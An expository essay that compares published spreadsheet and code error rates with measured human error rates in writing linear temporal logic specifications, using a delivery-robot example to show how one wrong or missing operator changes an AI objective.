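# Applying spreadsheet and code error rates to logical specifications of AI objectives

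## What spreadsheet and code error rates measure, and what a logical specification is

A formal specification describes what a system should do in a mathematical language, so that every statement has one exact meaning. The specifications considered here are sets of logical formulas that separate a system's acceptable behaviours from its unacceptable ones, without prescribing how to produce them. Engineers have long used such formulas to check programs, and researchers in robotics and machine learning now also give them to AI systems as objectives. Someone has to write the formulas, and a mistake in them gives the system the wrong objective.

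Nobody has a long record of how often people make mistakes in logical specifications. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people read and write one widely used logic, and they knew of virtually no earlier work on how people use it. The record for spreadsheets and computer programs goes back to the 1970s and 1980s. People who build spreadsheets get a few percent of the cells wrong, and programmers get a few percent of their statements wrong. These figures can serve as a first guess for logical formulas, but how good a guess depends on how researchers obtained them.

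### Where the familiar rates come from

The usual source for these error rates is Raymond Panko, a business-school researcher at the University of Hawaii who has collected error counts from many fields. According to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016), researchers in the 1980s noticed that people make errors at nearly the same rate in very different tasks, provided the tasks are about equally demanding. They expressed this as a base error rate, the long-term average number of errors per 100 actions. For a specification, this is the number of errors per 100 elements written, before anyone checks the work. The base error rate is usually 1% to 5% for simple but nontrivial mental actions, such as writing a sentence, doing a calculation or writing a line of a program. It is lower for purely mechanical actions; *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) puts it at 0.2% to 0.5%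 for typing and pointing.

The cleanest measurements come from the laboratory. An experimenter gives people a word problem, asks them to build a spreadsheet from it, and compares the result with a known solution, so in principle every error is counted. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) had 72 business students prepare a bid for building a wall in either lava rock or brick. The problem stated the wall's dimensions, the size of the crew, the hours, the wage, the price of the materials and the profit margin, and Panko's own solution took 25 cells. The students made 30 errors in total. Dividing by 1,800 cells (72 times 25) gives a cell error rate, the share of cells that are wrong, of 1.7%. Even so, 27 of the 72 spreadsheets contained an error. Eleven of the 30 errors came from forgetting that each crew had two people.

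Other experiments gave worse results. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) collects studies with about a thousand participants, and 51% of the spreadsheets they built had errors, although most had only 25 to 50 cells. The 2016 review averaged 14 laboratory studies, in which 967 people worked alone, and found an average cell error rate of 3.9%. This is probably the most convenient single number to use, but it averages widely varying rates. In the 2000 collection, the rates run from 1.0%, for students working in threes, to 21%, for an experiment that counted mistakes before people could correct them and divided by the number of formula cells only.

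Audits examine spreadsheets that organizations use. The 2016 review lists 85 intensive audits, most of them by commercial firms. These audits found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets. The auditors reported cell error rates for three of the spreadsheets, at 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5%. An auditor has no model solution to compare with, so these are rates of errors found, and they depend on how thoroughly the auditor searched. The intensive audits took about a person-week per spreadsheet. A set of quicker audits, at a little over three hours each, found errors in 0.9% of cells, and a check by software alone found errors in 0.4%.

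Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, accepted that errors are common but doubted that the audits support any reliable error rate. The studies define and look for errors in different ways and seldom describe their samples. One set of 30 audits, more than a third of the 85, concerned early versions of financing models. Its auditors reported "issues" that they raised with the developers, who then revised each model six times on average. Powell, Baker and Lawson also warned against applying laboratory rates to spreadsheets in real use, which are larger, take longer to build and are used repeatedly. Applying spreadsheet error rates to logical specifications is a much larger extrapolation than applying laboratory rates to working spreadsheets.

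The figures for programs come from code inspection, in which a team of three or more programmers reads a module line by line and records every error it finds. Companies kept the results, so the samples are large. Panko's table covers about 10,000 inspections from four collections. The average error rates are 1.9% of lines in more than 6,000 industrial inspections, 2.0% in the National Software Quality Experiment, 3.2% in 2,500 inspections at Cisco Systems, and 3.7% in 2.5 million lines of code at AT&T.

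These rates, too, count only the errors found. Panko estimates that a team catches 60% to 80% of the errors present, which would put the true rates between about 2.4% and 6.2%. By the time of an inspection, programmers have usually corrected some of their own mistakes, and compilers, which translate code for the machine, reject many others. Panko bases the error rates for programming on such inspections, but inspections are only a rough guide to how often people make mistakes as they write code.

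Testing then removes most of the remaining errors. For the residual error rate, the share of elements still wrong after checking and repair, Panko cites 0.1% to 0.3% of lines. A person who borrows "the error rate of software" may pick 3% or 0.2%, a fifteenfold difference, depending on the stage of the work.

### Linear temporal logic and a delivery robot

The logic that Greenman and colleagues studied is linear temporal logic, or LTL, a logic for statements about sequences of states. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 as a way to reason about programs. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, plain yes-or-no facts such as "the door is open", each of which is either true or false in any given state. A run of the system is a sequence of states, one after the other without end. Formulas combine the propositions with the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, implies) and with four operators that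 refer to time. Greenman and colleagues give plain readings of the four that come close to these:

| Operator | Reading |
|---|---|
| G x | x holds now and in every later state |
| F x | x holds at least once, now or later |
| X x | x holds in the next state |
| x U y | y holds at some point, and x holds in every state before that |

Consider a robot that carries parcels around a building. Its specification has two formulas:

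- G(not hazard)
- G(request implies F deliver)

The formula G(not hazard) requires that the robot is never in a hazardous state, so a single hazardous state anywhere in the run violates it. The formula G(request implies F deliver) requires that whenever there is a request, there is a delivery in that state or a later one. If the robot delivers after one request but never after the next, the run violates the formula. If two requests come in and one delivery follows, the run satisfies it, because that delivery makes F deliver true for both. The formula sets no deadline, so a delivery could still come however long the robot has kept someone waiting, and no finite observation can prove a violation.

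To give an AI system these formulas as its objective, engineers write a labelling function, which is code that reports which propositions are true in each state. They then search for the policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) that is most likely to satisfy the formulas. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) defines the best policy this way, and some of its test formulas have the same form as the robot's. One common method is to translate the formula into a state machine that tracks progress and train the system on rewards tied to that progress. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) follows this method.

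*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recommends logical objectives because they are "concise and intuitive to humans". The robot's specification is concise, but the error rate matters because that brevity is less useful if people's intuitions about such formulas are often wrong.

### When a borrowed rate carries over

The argument from general human error to logical formulas is at least two decades old. Holzmann, in *The Logic of Bugs*, a paper from Bell Laboratories, began from the industry estimate of one to ten residual defects per thousand lines of code. Holzmann compared it with The New York Times, which printed 10 to 15 corrections for an issue of 13,800 sentences, roughly one per thousand. Journalists and careful programmers seemed to be fallible to about the same degree. Holzmann then argued that once computers check programs against formulas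 automatically, the formulas are the last place where mistakes can hide, because people write those too. The paper puts no number on the formulas. Anyone who wants one has to take an error rate e from elsewhere, count the n elements of the specification, and work out the probability P that at least one of them is wrong:

P = 1 − (1 − e)^n

Here (1 − e) is the chance that one element is right, and (1 − e)ⁿ is the chance that all n are. With an error rate of 2%, the chance of at least one error is 18% for ten elements and 87% for a hundred. The 1996 paper on the wall experiment used this formula, which fit its data fairly well. For an error rate of 1.7% over 25 cells, the formula predicts that 34% of the spreadsheets will be wrong, and 38% were. Panko overstated the effect in the same paper when he wrote that a 1% error rate over ten or twenty cells brings the chance of an error very close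 to 100%. The formula gives 10% and 18%.

The multiplication assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one element does not make an error in another more or less likely. This is doubtful for formulas. Greenman and colleagues distinguish a mistake, which may be just a slip, from a misconception, which is a wrong idea about the subject. A person with a wrong idea about U is likely to misuse it every time. Suppose that 2% of formulas are wrong because one author in fifty has a misconception that makes all their formulas wrong. A specification of ten formulas by one author then has a 2% chance of containing an error, compared with about 18% if errors were independent, but when it does contain an error, all ten formulas are wrong. Such clustering lowers the chance that a specification contains any error and raises the number of errors in the ones that do.

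Even if errors are independent, the error rate e applies to logical specifications only if they match spreadsheets and code in the unit counted, the kind of author, the kinds of error counted, and the chance of detection.

Even for spreadsheets, the unit behind an error rate can be unclear. In *Correctness is not enough*, Pryor (2008) asked whether the published rates refer to all cells, to cells with formulas, or to unique formulas, since people copy one formula down a whole column. One spreadsheet that Pryor reviewed had 67,013 formula cells but only 351 unique formulas, so a 1% error rate would mean about 670 errors if the unit is the formula cell and three or four if it is the unique formula. The robot's specification can likewise be counted as two formulas or as eight symbols (three propositions and five connectives and operators). At Panko's 3.9%, the chance of at least one error is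 8% if the unit is the formula and 27% if it is the symbol, and neither count includes the labelling code that defines "hazard". Counting whole formulas would follow spreadsheet practice, but formulas vary greatly in size. One of the test formulas of Guo and colleagues contains nine propositions and thirteen connectives and operators, nested several layers deep.

The unit must also be about as hard to get right as a spreadsheet cell, since the 1% to 5% range holds only for tasks of similar difficulty. Some ordinary spreadsheet tasks have much higher error rates. Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026), in *Kale*, asked five graduate students what happens to a formula's cell range when someone inserts a row above, inside or below it. Of 15 answers, 7 were right. The sample is tiny, and predicting what a program will do differs from writing a formula, but working out what G or U implies for a given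 run looks more like that prediction task than like typing in a price.

Most participants in the spreadsheet experiments were students, while people who write LTL usually have some training in logic. It is unclear how much this matters. Panko and a colleague gave the wall problem to undergraduates, MBA students with little experience and MBA students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development experience, and found no significant difference in error rates. Holzmann held that experienced programmers make about as many mistakes as novices, but subtler ones. However, both comparisons concern the amount of practice at the same kind of work, which is different from training in logic.

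The hardest condition to meet may be matching the kinds of error counted. In the wall experiment, an error was a departure from the known solution. The experiment did not test whether 30% was a sensible profit margin or whether the company should have bid at all. Pryor observed that a reviewer cannot call a spreadsheet correct without a specification to compare it with, and that the specification also needs checking. A logical specification can contain formalization errors, where a formula does not mean what its author meant, and intent errors, where a formula captures the author's meaning exactly but that meaning is not what was wanted. Laboratory rates include errors of the first kind and, by design, almost none of the second.

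Holzmann gives an example of a formula that looks right but is too weak, meaning that it permits behaviour it should forbid. The requirement is that a telephone always gives a dial tone when the subscriber picks it up. The obvious translation, G(offhook implies F dialtone), has the same form as the robot's delivery formula. A subscriber can pick up, hear nothing, hang up and try again, and a dial tone on the later attempt satisfies the formula for both attempts. In the robot's case, a request that goes unanswered on Monday counts as answered if the customer repeats it on Tuesday and the robot delivers then. Each symbol in the formula is reasonable, but something is missing, and a count of wrong symbols would not include the omission. Omissions are also hard to count in spreadsheets. They made up 17 of the 30 errors in the wall experiment, where researchers could count them because they had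 a complete solution to compare with the students' work.

Without such a solution, the count depends on the chance of detection, which varies sharply with the type of error. Panko gives rough figures for spreadsheets: inspectors catch 85% to 99% of typing and pointing slips, 40% to 60% of errors in individual formulas, and close to none of the errors in the overall model, such as wrong requirements and omissions. Anyone who borrows an inspection rate from code must assume that inspectors of logic would do as well as inspectors of code. If a team finds two errors per hundred elements, the true rate is about 3% if it catches 70% of errors, but 10% if it catches only 20%.

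## Error rates measured when people write logical formulas

Researchers can count errors in logical formulas more completely than auditors can count them in spreadsheets. A computer can decide whether two LTL formulas permit the same runs, so anyone who has a correct formula can check an answer against it, even if the two are written differently. This largely removes the problem of undetected errors. Participants in such experiments also start from a given English sentence, which fixes what the formula should mean, so the measured rates include formalization errors but not intent errors.

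### Translating English into LTL

Greenman and colleagues began their study after a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it. The study then ran in four rounds over two years. In the first round, 90 students on a logic course at a US university wrote questions for one another, and a program favoured questions that drew conflicting answers. Greenman and colleagues picked the questions that had exposed the most misconceptions and put them to three further groups. Five of these questions asked for a translation from English into LTL. In most versions they concerned a panel of coloured lights:

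| Requirement | A correct formula |
|---|---|
| Whenever red is on, it goes off in the next state and comes back on in the one after | G(red implies (X(not red) and X(X red))) |
| Red is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first | (not red) U (red and X(G(not red))) |
| Red is never on for three states in a row | G(not(red and X red and X(X red))) |
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | G(red implies F blue) |
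| Red is on for zero or more states, then goes off for good | red U G(not red) |

The requirement about blue has the same form as the delivery robot's second formula. Participants also did the opposite task and explained given formulas in English. Writing produced about twice as many errors as reading in every group:

| Group | Formulas written | Wrong when writing LTL | Wrong when reading LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
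| 57 students (2021) | 285 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 58 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud (2022) | 55 | 47% | 24% |

The figure for the researchers is the most relevant to professional authors, but the least certain. All 29 had encountered LTL before, and 22 worked at least partly in formal methods or verification. However, each translated only two of the five sentences, so the 28% comes from 58 answers, of which about 16 were wrong. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 40%. The range is wider if people who get one answer wrong tend to get the other wrong too.

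The questions probably pushed all the rates up, because Greenman and colleagues wanted ones that provoke mistakes. Ordinary requirements also include easier sentences. Ambiguous English added some errors in 2021. Eighteen of the students' answers were correct under another reasonable reading of the sentence, for example that a light that "will turn on" must first be off. Counting these as correct would lower the error rate from 47% to about 41%. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole rate, though, because the students who thought aloud in 2022 gave no such answers and still got 47% wrong.

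Participants also had no software to show them which runs a formula permits. Such software might have helped them correct some mistakes, but Greenman and colleagues point out that a tool gives no warning when the system and the formula are wrong in the same way. In other ways, the task was easier than real work. Each requirement was a single sentence about three things that were either on or off, and participants didn't have to decide which requirements a system needs or whether several formulas were compatible.

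A follow-up study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested four more groups. It focused on a variant of LTL for runs that end. The variant has the same operators, but the last state has no successor, so X x is false there. Most questions asked for a formula in both ordinary LTL and the variant. Students on a UK course about self-programming agents got 21% of their formulas wrong in 2023 and 25% in 2024. The 24 respondents from a research symposium on the variant got 34% wrong, but they had only 15 minutes, and only ten finished in that time. Students of embedded systems at a US university, who wrote only ordinary LTL, got 66% wrong after reading a textbook chapter and 63% wrong on a harder set of questions after a lecture.

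The best result in either study comes from the UK students of 2023, who also took the earlier questionnaire on ordinary LTL, as homework, and got 92% of the answers right. Only five of the 19 questions asked for a formula, so the error rate for written formulas could be anywhere from zero to about 30%, which it would reach if every wrong answer was a written formula. These students were spending a term on a subject that depends on the logic, and they may well have written better formulas than the researchers did.

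### The missing G and other mistakes

The most common mistake was leaving out G. Of roughly 134 wrong formulas from the 2021 students, 47 had an error with G, usually a missing one. The researchers made this error in 7 of their 16 or so wrong answers. For each of the five sentences, every group wrote at least one formula that lacked a necessary G.

The effect is easy to see in the robot's delivery formula. Without G it becomes:

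request implies F deliver

This formula requires an eventual delivery only if there is a request in the first state. If there is none, the formula holds whatever happens afterwards, and the robot can ignore every later request. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, meaning that the formula holds only because its condition is false. A likely reason for the mistake is that the English word "whenever" both introduces a condition and extends the rule to all times, while "implies" introduces only the condition.

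Another frequent mistake concerns F. Asked to write that red is on in exactly one state, many people wrote:

F(red and X(G(not red)))

They seem to have read F as "go to the first state where red is on". But F accepts any later state where red is on, so if red flashes a hundred times, the last flash can satisfy the formula. Fifteen students and several of the researchers made this kind of error, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

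In the follow-up study, 24 answers mistakenly gave the formula for the last flash, but they came from only 14 people, because most of those who took the finite-run questionnaire repeated the mistake in both versions of the logic. This is direct evidence against treating errors as independent.

Mistakes with X were typical of beginners. Eleven answers in the follow-up by Greenman and colleagues translated "red is never on for three states in a row" as G(not X(X(X red))). These respondents apparently thought that three X's cover three states, but three X's refer only to the state three steps ahead. The formula is therefore too strong, because it forbids red in every state from the fourth onwards. It is also too weak, because it allows red in all of the first three states, which the requirement rules out.

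When reading formulas with U, people most often forgot that x U y requires y to happen at some point. Nine of the eleven students who thought aloud made this mistake. When writing formulas, people often added an operator that did not belong, such as the G in G(red) U (not red). A run satisfies this formula if red is off in the first state, because U then has no earlier states to constrain, so Greenman and colleagues are not quite right to describe it as unsatisfiable, meaning that no run satisfies it.

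Some errors came from the notation. The students in 2021 used Alloy, whose version of LTL calls the operator X "after". Several of them wrote it between two conditions, as they would in English. The software accepted this and silently inserted an "and" at each gap, which produced a valid formula with a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state" for the following year's course and reported the problem to the board that maintains Alloy, which agreed to make such formulas cause an error message. Better notation can thus lower the error rate without any change in the people who use it.

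People also leave out the G in computation tree logic (CTL), which describes systems whose future can branch. Its operator AG means "in every state of every possible future". In *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs*, Killich, Vehlken and colleagues (2026) studied 7,210 wrong CTL formulas from students on an introductory course, each paired with a correct formula. A language model proposed general repairs, and a program checked how many of the wrong formulas each repair turned into the correct one. Adding a missing AG corrected the most formulas, followed by replacing AX, which means "in every possible next state", with AG.

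But these two repairs fixed only 3.0% and 2.5% of the formulas, far below the share of missing G's among the LTL answers. Part of the difference comes from the method, which counted a repair only if it made the whole formula correct in one step, so a formula with a missing AG and a second mistake did not count. All the repairs together covered 36% of the CTL formulas, while the same method covered 79% of 12,482 wrong formulas in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Most errors in CTL therefore do not follow a simple pattern that a checker could look for. The data contain no correct first answers, so they give no error rate for either logic.

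### Repeated attempts with feedback

By far the largest collection of formulas comes from Alloy4Fun, a website where students practise Alloy. Alloy is a language for describing the design of a system in terms of sets and relations, and it includes the operators of LTL under English names such as "always". The site gives students a requirement in English to write as a formula, then compares their formula with a hidden correct one. If the two differ, the site shows a situation that only one of them permits, and the student can try again.

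Jovanovic and Sullivan (2024), in *Right or Wrong*, analysed 97,755 submissions that master's students at two Portuguese universities made between 2019 and 2023. Most of them used other kinds of logic. After Jovanovic and Sullivan had removed empty and unusable submissions, 6,269 with LTL operators remained:

| Result | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,513 | 24% |
| Too weak | 1,015 | 16% |
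| Too strong | 748 | 12% |
| Too weak in some situations and too strong in others | 1,831 | 29% |
| Did not compile | 1,162 | 19% |

The 76% error rate overstates how often people get LTL formulas wrong, because it counts every submission. A student who succeeds on the fifth try contributes four wrong submissions and one correct one, so the students who struggle most have the most weight. A smaller distortion lowers the rate, because students who already had a correct formula often submitted a reworded version of it.

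The results per exercise are closer to a base error rate. Two of the site's models, one of a train station and one of a file system's trash can, consist largely or entirely of LTL exercises. Students solved 23% of the train station exercises and 41% of the trash can exercises on the first try. The failures include formulas that did not compile, which an author would notice at once. With the site's feedback, students eventually solved 61% and 81%, respectively. They gave up on the rest after about eight submissions on average.

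The final failure rates of 39% and 19% are a kind of residual error rate, and they are high given how much help the students had. The hidden formula served as a test oracle, an independent way to tell whether an answer is right. Someone writing a specification for a new system has no such formula. However, the students were learners with nothing at stake, and an engineer would not hand over a formula known to be wrong.

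Of the 3,594 submitted LTL formulas that compiled but were wrong, 79% permitted something they should have forbidden, although many of these were also too strict in other situations. A typical exercise required that a protected file is never in the trash. One student left out "always" and wrote only that no protected file is in the trash, so the formula applied only to the first state.

To find out how far the wrong formulas were from correct ones, Jovanovic and Sullivan used a program that tries each change on a fixed list, such as inserting or replacing an operator, one at a time. It repaired 20% of the wrong LTL formulas. Almost all the successful LTL insertions added the operator "always". The list does not include every possible change, but the low success rate suggests that a wrong formula usually contains more than one wrong or missing element.

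Different students also made the same mistakes. Across all the logics on the site, 12,459 submissions were too weak, but they had only 1,225 distinct meanings. Asking two people to write the same formula independently is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because both may make the same mistake.

Expressing time is only one source of difficulty. In first-order logic, which uses "for all" and "there is" but has no operators for time, 24% of submissions were correct, the same as for LTL. In simple relational logic, 37% were correct.

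### Realistic rules in three notations

The exercises so far concern lights, files and trains. *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language and property specification patterns* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) used rules closer to those companies have to follow. In one task, the rule was that once someone finds lead contamination, a certified renovator must be present during all cleaning until the renovation ends. The other tasks concerned loans, surgery and the distribution of safety leaflets.

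Czepa and colleagues randomly assigned 215 computer science students at the University of Vienna to one of three notations: LTL, an event processing language, or property specification patterns. The event language describes sequences of events to look for in a stream and the verdict that each sequence causes. The patterns are ready-made phrases, such as "a leads to b" and "a precedes b", which software can translate into LTL. The students received a short introduction a week in advance, could bring notes, and had 90 minutes to formalize five rules on paper.

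Three experts graded every answer for its form and its meaning. The average scores for meaning were:

| Group | LTL | Event language | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Master's students | 31% | 50% | 47% |
| At least one year of industry experience | 31% | 44% | 49% |

These scores include partial credit, so a score of 28% does not mean that 28% of the formulas were correct. But the highest LTL score was 68%, so none of the 70 people whose LTL answers were analyzed got all five rules right. Participants with industry experience, who came from both courses, did no better in LTL than the master's students. Their experience was in computing generally, not in logic.

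The scores were low partly because people had only one week to prepare and worked on paper, where they could not check even the form of a formula. The comparison between notations is more robust, because all three groups worked under the same conditions. Patterns probably helped because they contain the operators that people forget. For example, the phrase "a leads to b" stands for G(a implies F b), so someone who uses it cannot leave out the G.

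People were also poor judges of their own formulas. Among the master's students who used LTL, 46% of responses agreed that the formalization was correct, while the average score for meaning was 31%.

Even the introduction to the experiment contains a doubtful formula. Czepa and colleagues illustrate correct LTL with the rule that activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened, which they write as (not activity2) U activity1. Since U requires its right-hand side to happen at some point, the formula rejects a run in which neither activity takes place, although the English rule allows it. The weaker form of "until" that the same paper defines would have avoided the problem. Nine of the eleven students showed the same misunderstanding of U when they thought aloud.

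### Reading formulas and drawing conclusions

Before LTL became popular in robotics, psychologists and software engineers studied how people reason with Z, a notation that describes a program's states and operations using sets and logic. These experiments measure how often trained people misjudge what a formula implies, not how often they write wrong formulas. Such misjudgments matter because authors and reviewers have to work out what a formula implies whenever they check their work.

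In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested 120 people with an average of 4.6 years' experience of Z. In a pilot, every participant made the same mistake translating one simple piece of Z into English. In the main experiments, participants read a few lines of Z and chose a conclusion from a list, without time pressure. One task stated that if the temperature of a nuclear reactor's cooler exceeds a maximum, the reactor's status is not "Ok". Participants were told that the status was not "Ok" and had to say what followed about the temperature. Nothing follows, since the status can have other causes.

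In the experiment on such if-then rules, people chose the right conclusion in 79% of tasks about abstract shapes and colours and in 90% of tasks about realistic systems. But in the other experiments, which covered "and", "or", "some" and "all", people did better with abstract material on many of the tasks.

The logical form made a large difference. People drew the right conclusion 98% of the time when they knew that the "if" part was true, but only 73% recognized that nothing follows when they knew that it was false. Vinter and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these results and used it to compare two ways of writing a rule for a missile system. An expert had an estimated 4.4% chance of missing the right conclusion if the rule required reasoning backwards, and a 0.5% chance if it allowed reasoning forwards. For a novice given the backward rule with single letters in place of meaningful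 names, the chance was about 40%. These estimates are rough, because the model explained only 18% of the variation in people's answers. *Evaluating formal specifications* (Vinter, 1998), the thesis that reports the experiments, concludes that both the grammar of a formula and the reader's experience affect how people reason about it.

*Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014) reports similar figures for 25 students near the end of a course on Z. The students answered 89% of questions about common symbols correctly and 83% of questions about a single implication. They answered 66% correctly when one implication was inside another, and 63% when an operation left some situations undefined, where the reader has to notice that something is missing.

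Error rates for reading formulas range from a few percent to more than a third, depending on the formula. The 15% to 24% that Greenman and colleagues found for LTL is in the middle of this range. Reading is only part of checking a specification. Experiments have tested the whole task with people checking specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measured quantities and time intervals.

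### From whole formulas to single symbols

At first sight, all these rates are far above the 1% to 5% that Panko gives for spreadsheets and programs. The researchers' 28% is about seven times the average cell error rate of 3.9% in laboratory studies, and the students' 47% is twelve times as high. But a formula is a larger unit than a cell. The correct formulas for Greenman and colleagues' five sentences contain between five and ten symbols, or about eight on average, if every proposition, connective and operator counts as one. Solving the earlier equation P = 1 − (1 − e)^n for e, with P as the share of wrong formulas and n as the number of symbols in each, gives the error rate per symbol:

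e = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

This comes to about 4% per symbol for the researchers and about 8% for the students. The correct LTL formulas in Alloy4Fun have about 16 elements on average, so by the same calculation, first-try failure rates of 59% and 77% correspond to about 5% and 9% per element. The researchers' rate is almost the same as the laboratory rate for spreadsheet cells, and the learners' rates are about one and a half to two and a half times as high.

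The agreement is only weak support for applying the spreadsheet rate to logical formulas. The calculation counts a missing G as a wrong symbol and assumes that errors are independent, which the repeated mistakes in the follow-up study contradict. If wrong formulas usually contain several errors, as the attempts at automatic repair suggest, the share of wrong symbols is higher than calculated. However, the questions were chosen to be difficult, and ordinary requirements would produce fewer errors.

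If errors are independent, a specification of ten formulas has a 33% chance of containing at least one error at a rate of 3.9% per formula. At the researchers' rate of 28% per formula, the chance is 96% before anyone checks the work. The chance is also 96% if the 3.9% rate applies to each symbol and each formula has eight symbols.

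## Whether short declarative rules contain fewer errors

One objection to applying spreadsheet error rates to specifications is that specifications are much shorter. At the laboratory rate of 3.9% per cell, a spreadsheet with a thousand cells would have about 39 wrong cells. At 4% per symbol, a specification of ten formulas with eight symbols each would have about three wrong symbols, roughly a twelfth as many errors.

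However, a short specification is still unlikely to have no errors. At an error rate of 4% per symbol, a specification can have only two symbols if it is to have at least a 90% chance of being free of errors. At 1% per symbol it can have ten, and at 0.2%, a typical rate for lines of code after testing, it can have 52. The delivery robot's two formulas have eight symbols in total. Shortness therefore reduces the number of errors, but it makes a specification safe only if a single error does little damage and errors can occur only in the formulas.

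### How the unit changes the comparison

The researchers' 28% of wrong LTL formulas corresponds to about 4% of symbols only if every proposition, connective and operator counts as a symbol. With other ways of counting, the same conversion gives other rates:

| Elements per formula (n) | Error rate per element, researchers (28% of formulas wrong) | Error rate per element, students (47% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
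| 5 | 6.4% | 11.9% |
| 8 | 4.0% | 7.6% |
| 16 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

The correct formulas in Greenman and colleagues' survey contain three to seven connectives and operators, or about five on average, not counting propositions. Jovanovic and Sullivan report an average of sixteen for Alloy4Fun, but they counted every node of the syntax tree, the diagram that shows how the parts of a formula fit together. On average, only two of those sixteen nodes are operators for time.

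Five is probably the fairest count to compare with Panko's range of 1% to 5%. That range applies to actions that take some thought, and writing "red" for a red light takes almost none, so including the propositions would lower the error rate by adding easy elements. By this count the researchers' error rate was 6.4%, slightly above Panko's range. But with so few answers, sampling error alone would allow a rate anywhere from 3.9% to 9.7%.

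Of the three figures for the researchers, 2.0% is the least reliable, because it assumes that they would still have got only 28% wrong if the formulas had been twice as long.

None of this affects the chance that a whole specification contains an error, as long as the rate and the length use the same unit. Multiplying a rate per cell by the number of formulas gives the wrong answer. A reader who sees that a specification has "only ten lines" is likely to make this mistake.

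### What one wrong operator does

Eleven students in Panko's wall experiment forgot that each crew had two people. This mistake halved the labour cost but left the materials cost correct, so the bid was wrong only in its amount. Many spreadsheet errors are like this, although an error in a cell that other cells depend on can spread widely.

An operator in a logical formula has no amount by which it can be slightly wrong. The robot's delivery formula, G(request implies F deliver), has one connective and two temporal operators. The table shows what happens when an author drops or replaces one of them and leaves the rest unchanged:

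| Formula written | Behaviour it wrongly permits | Behaviour it wrongly forbids |
|---|---|---|
| request implies F deliver | Ignoring requests made after the first state | None |
| X(request implies F deliver) | Ignoring requests made in any state but the second | None |
| F(request implies F deliver) | Ignoring requests, provided that at least one state has no request or at least one delivery takes place | None |
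| G(request implies deliver) | None | Taking any time at all to deliver |
| G(request implies X deliver) | None | Failing to deliver in exactly the next state |
| G(request implies G deliver) | None | Ever ceasing to deliver after a request |
| G(request and F deliver) | None | Any state without a request |
| G(request if and only if F deliver) | None | Any state without a request while a delivery is still to come |
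| G(request or F deliver) | Never delivering again while requests continue in every state | Resting for good when nobody has asked for anything |

All nine are valid LTL, so software that checks only a formula's form accepts them. Some barely resemble the requirement. A robot can violate F(request implies F deliver) only if there is a request in every state and it never delivers anything. The formula with "and" can hold only if customers send requests without a pause.

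Every change to G makes this formula too weak, and every change to F makes it too strong. This is because G is the strongest of the three operators that can precede a condition: if something holds in every state, it also holds now, in the next state and at some point. F is the weakest, because something that holds now, next or always also holds at some point. A mistake in F makes the formula impossible to satisfy, so a search for a policy that satisfies it will probably fail or return something strange. Every good robot still satisfies the formula when the mistake is in G, so observing good behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake. The missing G, the most common mistake in the surveys, is of this second kind.

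The robot's other formula, G(not hazard), is even more sensitive to errors. It has three symbols, and without "not" it becomes G(hazard), which requires the robot to be in a hazardous state at all times.

Such changes are common in practice. Jovanovic and Sullivan looked at wrong formulas that students had submitted in identical form at least ten times. Of the 802 such submissions that used LTL, 26% had a wrong operator and 18% lacked one. Across all the logics, students often used Alloy's "in", which means that one set lies inside another, when they needed to express that two sets overlap. For the rule that components built of dangerous parts are also dangerous, 20 submissions treated a component as dangerous if its parts lie inside the set of dangerous things. An empty set lies inside every set, so under this formula a component with no parts counts as dangerous.

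Some errors do less damage. Students also put "always" in front of formulas that were already correct, which changed nothing. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022), a paper on software that writes database queries, gives an example of a mild one-symbol error. A reference query meant to find airlines with at least 10 flights used "more than 10" instead, so it is wrong only for airlines with exactly 10 flights. Errors in numerical limits resemble spreadsheet errors in this respect, and a specification contains more numerical limits than are apparent from its formulas.

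### What specifications look like in the nuclear industry

The survey questions were deliberately tricky and may not resemble the formulas that engineers write for their work. In *User-friendly formal specification languages*, Pakonen, Pang and colleagues (2016) collected 1,079 such formulas, called formal properties, from VTT, a Finnish technical research centre that checks control systems for nuclear power plants. Two analysts, each with about eight years of practical experience, wrote them all for four clients' projects between 2014 and 2016. They used the properties for model checking, in which a program searches every possible run of a model of the system for one that breaks the formula.

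Most of the properties are simple. About 87% are in LTL, and almost all the others are in PSL, an industrial language that extends LTL and makes sequences of events easier to write. The most common form by far, at 60%, is G(p implies q), which means that whenever p is true, q is true at the same moment. This form and properties that require only that something is always true or always false make up two thirds of the collection, and all of them consist of a G in front of a condition that does not involve time. The form of the robot's delivery formula, G(p implies F q), accounts for 2.9%.

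The operators that caused trouble in the surveys are rare here. U appears in 0.8% of the LTL properties and X in 13%, whereas two of the five survey sentences called for U and three for X. A 28% error rate is therefore probably too high for an experienced analyst who mainly writes rules about what must be true at one moment. However, G appears in 99.5% of the LTL properties, so the most common mistake could occur in nearly all of them. Pakonen and colleagues don't report how often the analysts' formulas were wrong.

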